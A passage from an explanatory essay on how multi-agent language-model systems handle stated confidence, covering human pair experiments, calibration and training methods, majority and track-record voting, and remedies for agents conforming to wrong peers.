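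In the first experiment, 15 pairs of similar ability did better than their better members. In the second, with 11 pairs, the researchers secretly added noise to one or both partners' displays. Most pairs in which one partner was less than 40% as sensitive as the other did worse than the better partner. A line fitted to all the results in this experiment shows pairs breaking even, doing only as well as their better members, at a sensitivity ratio of about 0.43, close to the predicted 0.41. In another experiment, 11 pairs beat their better members even though the researchers never told them which answers were right.

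A weak partner may do more harm than necessary when pairs talk freely. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, a review of this research, describes a follow-up in which partners could express confidence only through a non-verbal system that the experimenters supplied. With this system, working with a much weaker partner no longer did any harm, but partners of similar ability gained less than they did by talking.

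### When people match each other's confidence

Partners who use confidence to settle disagreements need to mean the same thing by "fairly sure". In 2017, Dan Bang and colleagues reported that people adjust to each other's confidence, which the researchers called *confidence matching*. According to *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2026), participants in Bang's experiment answered alone and then saw their partner's answer and confidence rating. A computer took the more confident answer as the pair's. Partners' ratings became more alike than those of people working in isolation, especially when the researchers gave feedback. Matching brought larger gains when partners had similar ability.

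Matching removes a difference in confidence whether or not it reflects a difference in ability, as the example of A, B and C shows. If C learns from its colleagues to say 70% instead of 95%, the majority decides again, and the group's accuracy rises from 60% to 74.2%. But suppose C really is right 95% of the time. If it says so, its answer decides every question, and the group is also right 95% of the time. If it says 70% to match the others, the majority decides, and the group is right only 88.9% of the time.

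Programs that put everyone's confidence on a common scale have the same weakness. *Does interaction matter?* adjusted partners' ratings in this way and picked the more confident answer. The adjustment helped slightly when the weaker partner was more than about 60% as sensitive as the stronger one, and hurt slightly when the weaker partner was less sensitive than that.

Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which the less confident partner raised their confidence more than the more confident one lowered theirs, so matching each other's confidence can leave both too sure. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* mentions earlier work in which overconfident pairs made more additional errors than well-calibrated or underconfident pairs.

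Blanchard and colleagues also tested whether matching explains the benefit of working together. They gave 105 pairs general knowledge questions. Partners worked alone, saw each other's answers and ratings on a screen, or discussed the questions aloud. Matching happened quickly in both social conditions, but it predicted gains in accuracy only when partners used the screen. The pairs who talked were the most accurate. When partners can ask for reasons, they seem to depend less on agreeing what a number means. Agents that exchange only answers and scores are more like the pairs who used the screen.

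### Remedies that keep confidence and repair it

Some designers of debate systems try to correct agents' miscalibrated confidence, because weighting votes by confidence can improve on a plain vote when scores tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. One early system, ReConcile (2023), had different models discuss a question and then took a confidence-weighted vote. Yang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Calibration and Rationalization for LLMs via Multi-Agent Deliberation*, note that ReConcile rescaled the agents' stated confidence by a manual rule. A rule like this that treats every model alike can shrink C's advantage, but C's 95% will still count for more than A's 70%.

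Yang and colleagues tried to use discussion to produce better-calibrated confidence scores. Agents with different tools answered first. A second set of agents then argued for the different answers, checked one another's claims by searching, revised their votes and explained any change in their confidence. The system averaged these revised scores to get its final confidence. With GPT-3.5 used for the discussion, the method had a lower calibration error than earlier methods on four of six question sets.

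Zijie Lin and Bryan Hooi proposed in 2025 that debating agents should see one another's confidence scores after a separate step calibrates them. Elahi and colleagues later tested this design alongside their own methods, using 14 open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. For each of five sets of questions, six pairs of models debated for one round. The questions covered reading comprehension, people's stances on an issue, hate speech and college subjects. The table shows the difference between each method's weighted F1, an accuracy score, and that of the better single agent, averaged over the five sets. The methods that use confidence relied on the agents' own reports, except DebUnc, which has its own measure of uncertainty.

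| Method | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Plain debate | −3.6 |
| Debate with confidence scores shown (Lin and Hooi's design) | −3.4 |
| DebUnc, with a vote between two agents | −8.9 |
| Debate only if the agents first disagree | +1.0 |
| Gated fusion (Elahi and colleagues) | +1.2 |
| Learned weights for each answer (Elahi and colleagues) | +1.3 |

Showing agents the scores made almost no difference to the debate. Other researchers ran this test, with two small models and a single round, and the design might do better in its original setting. The result still suggests that giving agents calibrated scores doesn't ensure that they use them well.

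*Gated fusion*, the main method of Elahi and colleagues, leaves fewer decisions to the agents. The program first uses validation questions to adjust each model's confidence to match its accuracy. After the debate, it accepts an agent's revised answer only if the agent's log-odds have risen by more than a learned threshold, and otherwise keeps the agent's first answer. Finally, it combines the two agents' log-odds. For example, suppose the threshold is 0.6 and an agent moves from 70% to 80% confidence. Its log-odds rise by only 0.54, so the program keeps its first answer at 70%. If the other agent gives a different answer at 60%, the program chooses the first agent's answer and reports 61% confidence, or 57% after the discount of 0.65 for shared evidence.

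As the table shows, gated fusion was about as accurate as debating only on disagreement, which ignores confidence. Its advantage is a better confidence score for the final answer. Elahi and colleagues measured each system's accuracy as it discarded the answers it was least sure of, averaged over different cut-offs. By this measure, gated fusion beat debate on disagreement by a median of 2.2 to 2.4 points, depending on how they estimated confidence. This matters more if a person will check the doubtful answers than if the system has to answer everything.

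### Training agents to state and use confidence

A program that corrects the scores afterwards doesn't change how agents respond to them. In the experiment mentioned earlier, where agents gave scores from 0 to 10, Zhu and colleagues trained the agents instead. The training rewards an agent by the logarithm of its stated confidence when right, and by the logarithm of one minus its confidence when wrong. An agent that is right 60% of the time gets an average reward of −0.67 if it states 60%, but −1.23 if it states 95%, so the training discourages overconfidence like C's. A second part of the reward depends on whether the agent's answer is right after it has read its peers' answers and scores, which encourages it to learn when to trust them.

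Zhu and colleagues also explain why training might be necessary. They build on work by Hyeong Kyu Choi and colleagues, who modelled debate among copies of one language model that give every peer the same weight. In these modelled debates, an agent's belief in the right answer may rise or fall in a particular debate but stays the same on average, so talking doesn't help. Zhu and colleagues prove that the average belief rises if agents give more weight to confident answers and confident answers are more often right. The second condition is less certain, because confidence in the teams Bertalanič and Fortuna studied was only weakly related to correctness before any training.

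In the main test, five copies of a model debated for five rounds. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with a majority vote of the copies' first answers, averaged over six sets of questions.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain debate | −4.0 | −1.7 |
| Debate from more varied first answers | +0.7 | +1.1 |
| The same, with training to find the best answer but no reward for confidence | −0.3 | +1.5 |
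| Debate with trained confidence | +1.3 | +2.5 |
| Trained confidence and more varied first answers | +1.7 | +2.4 |

Training for confidence turned a loss into a small gain. The fairest way to isolate the effect of confidence is to compare the third row with the last, since both include training and varied first answers. The reward for confidence added 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. Trained confidence alone helped most on GPQA and ARC-Challenge, which were not used in training. It beat the majority vote there by 1.5 and 3.1 points for Qwen and by 6.2 and 5.0 for Llama.

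The trained debate does better than a majority vote, but it uses 25 responses (five rounds among five copies), while the vote uses five. A fairer test would compare the debate with a vote over 25 answers. Training also requires access to the model's weights, so a designer who rents a model from another company usually can't do it.

### Remedies that discard stated confidence

A designer can avoid these difficulties by ignoring how certain agents say they are, most simply by collecting their answers independently and taking a majority vote. An overconfident agent then has one vote like any other, and no peer can defer to it. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, majority voting beat plain debate by an average of 4.0 points for Qwen and 1.7 for Llama, using a fifth as many responses.

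But discussion can sometimes recover an answer that only one agent knows, which a vote can't. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026), groups of three agents discussed versions of the Wason task, a logic puzzle in which players choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Answers were scored from 0 to 1, with credit for each card. The average score rose during discussion by 0.10 to 0.18 when no agent had the fully correct answer at the start, and by 0.10 to 0.12 when one did. It fell by 0.02 when two did and by 0.11 when all three did.

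It would therefore be best to discuss only when most agents are wrong, but a program doesn't have that information. Debating only when agents disagree is a common substitute, and it worked well in the tests by Elahi and colleagues. It would have worked less well on Tak and colleagues' puzzle, where, among groups whose members began with the same answer, 1,242 were wrong and 543 were right.

Tak and colleagues also tested how much discussion would improve if agents had perfect information about one another. A facilitator who knew the correct solution rated each agent's current answer from 1 to 5 and shared the ratings with the group. This improved the results only modestly, partly because the best agent in each group already scored 0.78 on average before the discussion. So even perfect calibration may not make up for the way agents discuss. Real agents' own ratings would be worse. Agents with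 wrong answers asked to speak with more urgency than those with right ones, and agents' implicit confidence was moderately calibrated before the discussion but not during it. A designer using implicit confidence should therefore record it before the agents read each other's messages.

### Track records as weights

Weighting agents by how often they have been right in the past avoids relying on the confidence they state. In the example, a program that knew the records of A, B and C would give them weights of 0.85, 0.85 and 0.41 and be right 74.2% of the time. A short record would be enough. If the weights of A and B were already known and C were tested on 20 questions, C could outvote A and B together only by getting at least 17 right by luck, which has a probability of about 1.6%.

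Track records do for agents what free feedback did for people, who learned from it to discount overconfident advisors. But a track record gives only an agent's average accuracy. It shows that C is the least accurate agent, but not when C happens to know the answer. Bahrami and colleagues found this limit in 14 pairs of people who learned the correct answer after every trial but could tell each other only their choices. When they disagreed, a computer picked one of them at random to decide. These pairs did about as well as their better member, whereas pairs who could share their confidence on each trial had outperformed theirs. Track records can raise a larger group above its best member, as they do with A, B and C, but in a pair they only show which member to follow.

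A record can also include the confidence an agent stated for each answer. If C always says 95%, the program treats C's 95% as 60%, which is the same as using C's overall accuracy. If an agent is right 90% of the time when it says 99% and half the time when it says 80%, the program replaces each claim with the accuracy recorded at that level. This recalibration needs more test questions than an overall record does, because it has to estimate accuracy at several levels of confidence.

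The learned weights that Elahi and colleagues tested combine both ideas. Each agent answers before and after the debate, which makes four votes in all. The program multiplies the log-odds of each vote by a weight learned on validation questions, so votes from more reliable agents or stages of the debate count more. On the college questions, this method was the best at ranking answers by how likely they were to be right, but it was less consistent on the other sets.

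### Resisting wrong peers and accepting right ones

Changing the vote doesn't help if agents have already abandoned correct answers, so some researchers have tried to make agents yield less to their peers. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested these remedies on 23 open models. Each model answered a question alone, then again after reading that four peers had all given a different answer. When the peers were wrong, the models switched from a correct answer to the peers' answer on 22.8% of MMLU exam questions, 54.8% of GPQA science questions and 71.0% of SimpleQA questions, which ask for isolated facts.

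Hussain and Nielbo also compared peers who simply stated the wrong answer with peers who stated it with great certainty. The certain peers were less persuasive on all three sets of questions, at 18.6%, 48.2% and 58.3%, and at least 21 of the 23 models followed this pattern on each set. This is direct evidence against the view that agents yield to confident peers, at least when several peers agree. Hao and colleagues had found that Qwen3-Plus was more likely to adopt a peer's answer when the peer claimed to be correct, but that result came from one peer and one model. Neither experiment included a hedged message. Hussain and Nielbo also used only one version of each prompt, so a different way of sounding certain might have a different effect.

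To evaluate remedies, Hussain and Nielbo measured two rates. *Resistance* is how often a model keeps a correct answer when its peers are wrong. *Receptivity* is how often a wrong model adopts the correct answer when its peers are right. An agent that always ignores its peers has perfect resistance and no receptivity. The table shows how much each remedy changed the two rates on MMLU, in percentage points.

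| Remedy | Resistance | Receptivity | Pays if the agent is right in more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate (adds a peer with another wrong answer) | +1.5 | −3.7 | 71% of disagreements |
| Question Distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 | 53% |
| Empowered Persona | +4.5 | −9.5 | 68% |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 | 66% |
| Anchored Reconsideration (asks the model to move only for a reason it can name) | +4.9 | −10.7 | 69% |
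| Reasoning step by step before answering | +2.6 | +2.2 | Any share |

The last column follows from the other two. Consider only disagreements in which either the agent or its peers are right. If the agent is right in a share *w* of them, a remedy that adds *R* points of resistance and costs *C* points of receptivity leads to more correct answers when

*w* × *R* > (1 − *w*) × *C*, or equivalently *w* > *C* / (*R* + *C*)

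Reflection therefore helps on MMLU only if the agent is right about twice as often as its unanimous peers when they disagree, which is rare among equally accurate agents. If the agent and its four peers are each right 70% of the time on a two-way question, with independent errors, the peers are right in 93% of such disagreements. If the four peers share all their errors, they are right in half of them, and Reflection still does more harm than good. It would help if the peers were much weaker than the agent or were trying to mislead it. On SimpleQA, where models gave way most easily, Reflection raised resistance by 10.0 points and lowered receptivity by 8.0, so it helps there if the agent is right in more than about 44% of disagreements.

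The five remedies other than reasoning lie close to a single line, along which more resistance means less receptivity. Telling an agent to be firmer makes it give less weight to every peer, right or wrong, because the instruction doesn't help it tell which peers are right. Hussain and Nielbo designed Anchored Reconsideration to avoid this trade-off by asking the agent to decide on the merits, but it fell on the same line.

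Reasoning can supply new information, but only if the agent can work out the answer. On MMLU subjects such as mathematics and physics, it raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. On subjects that mostly depend on recall, it changed neither rate reliably. On GPQA and SimpleQA, it increased resistance but reduced receptivity, as the other remedies did. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects into these two groups after seeing the general pattern, although a rater who knew nothing about the study sorted 56 of the 57 the same way. They expect that looking up the answer or running a tool would help in more cases, but they did not test this.

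A dissenting peer can also help if it gives the correct answer. With one such peer, models abandoned their own correct answers less often, by 7.5 points on MMLU and 16.0 on SimpleQA. Devil's Advocate, in which the dissenter gives a wrong answer, barely improved resistance, so assigning one agent to disagree isn't enough.

### Which remedy suits which condition

To choose between these remedies, a designer can give the agents a few hundred questions with known answers and record their first answers and scores. The designer can then check how accurate each agent is, whether its scores vary with its accuracy, and whether the agents make the same mistakes.

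| Condition | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Agents give nearly the same score on every question, or no test questions are available | Majority vote on independent first answers |
| Agents differ in accuracy, but their scores say little about particular questions | Votes weighted by track record |
| Scores separate each agent's right answers from its wrong ones | Recalibrate each agent separately, then add log-odds |
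| Several agents make the same mistakes | Reduce their combined weight, or replace some with a different model |
| Agents can derive or check the answer | Have each agent do so before it reads its peers' messages |
| Peers are much weaker than the agent, or may be hostile | An instruction that increases resistance |
| A person will rely on the group's confidence | Discount the combined confidence until it matches results on test questions |

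Several conditions can hold at once. For example, a team of copies of one model that always claim 100% confidence needs both independent answers and at least one different model. Neither change requires correcting the copies' confidence.

Remedies that rely on test questions work only as long as the agents behave as they did in the test. A new version of a model may be more accurate but state its confidence differently, as the two versions of Claude Opus did, so designers should repeat the test whenever they replace a model. The questions should also resemble the ones the group will face. C might be right 60% of the time on history and 90% on chemistry, and a single record covering both would give it too much weight on history and too little on chemistry. If designers can't obtain suitable questions, a majority vote is safer, because an overconfident agent still gets only one vote.
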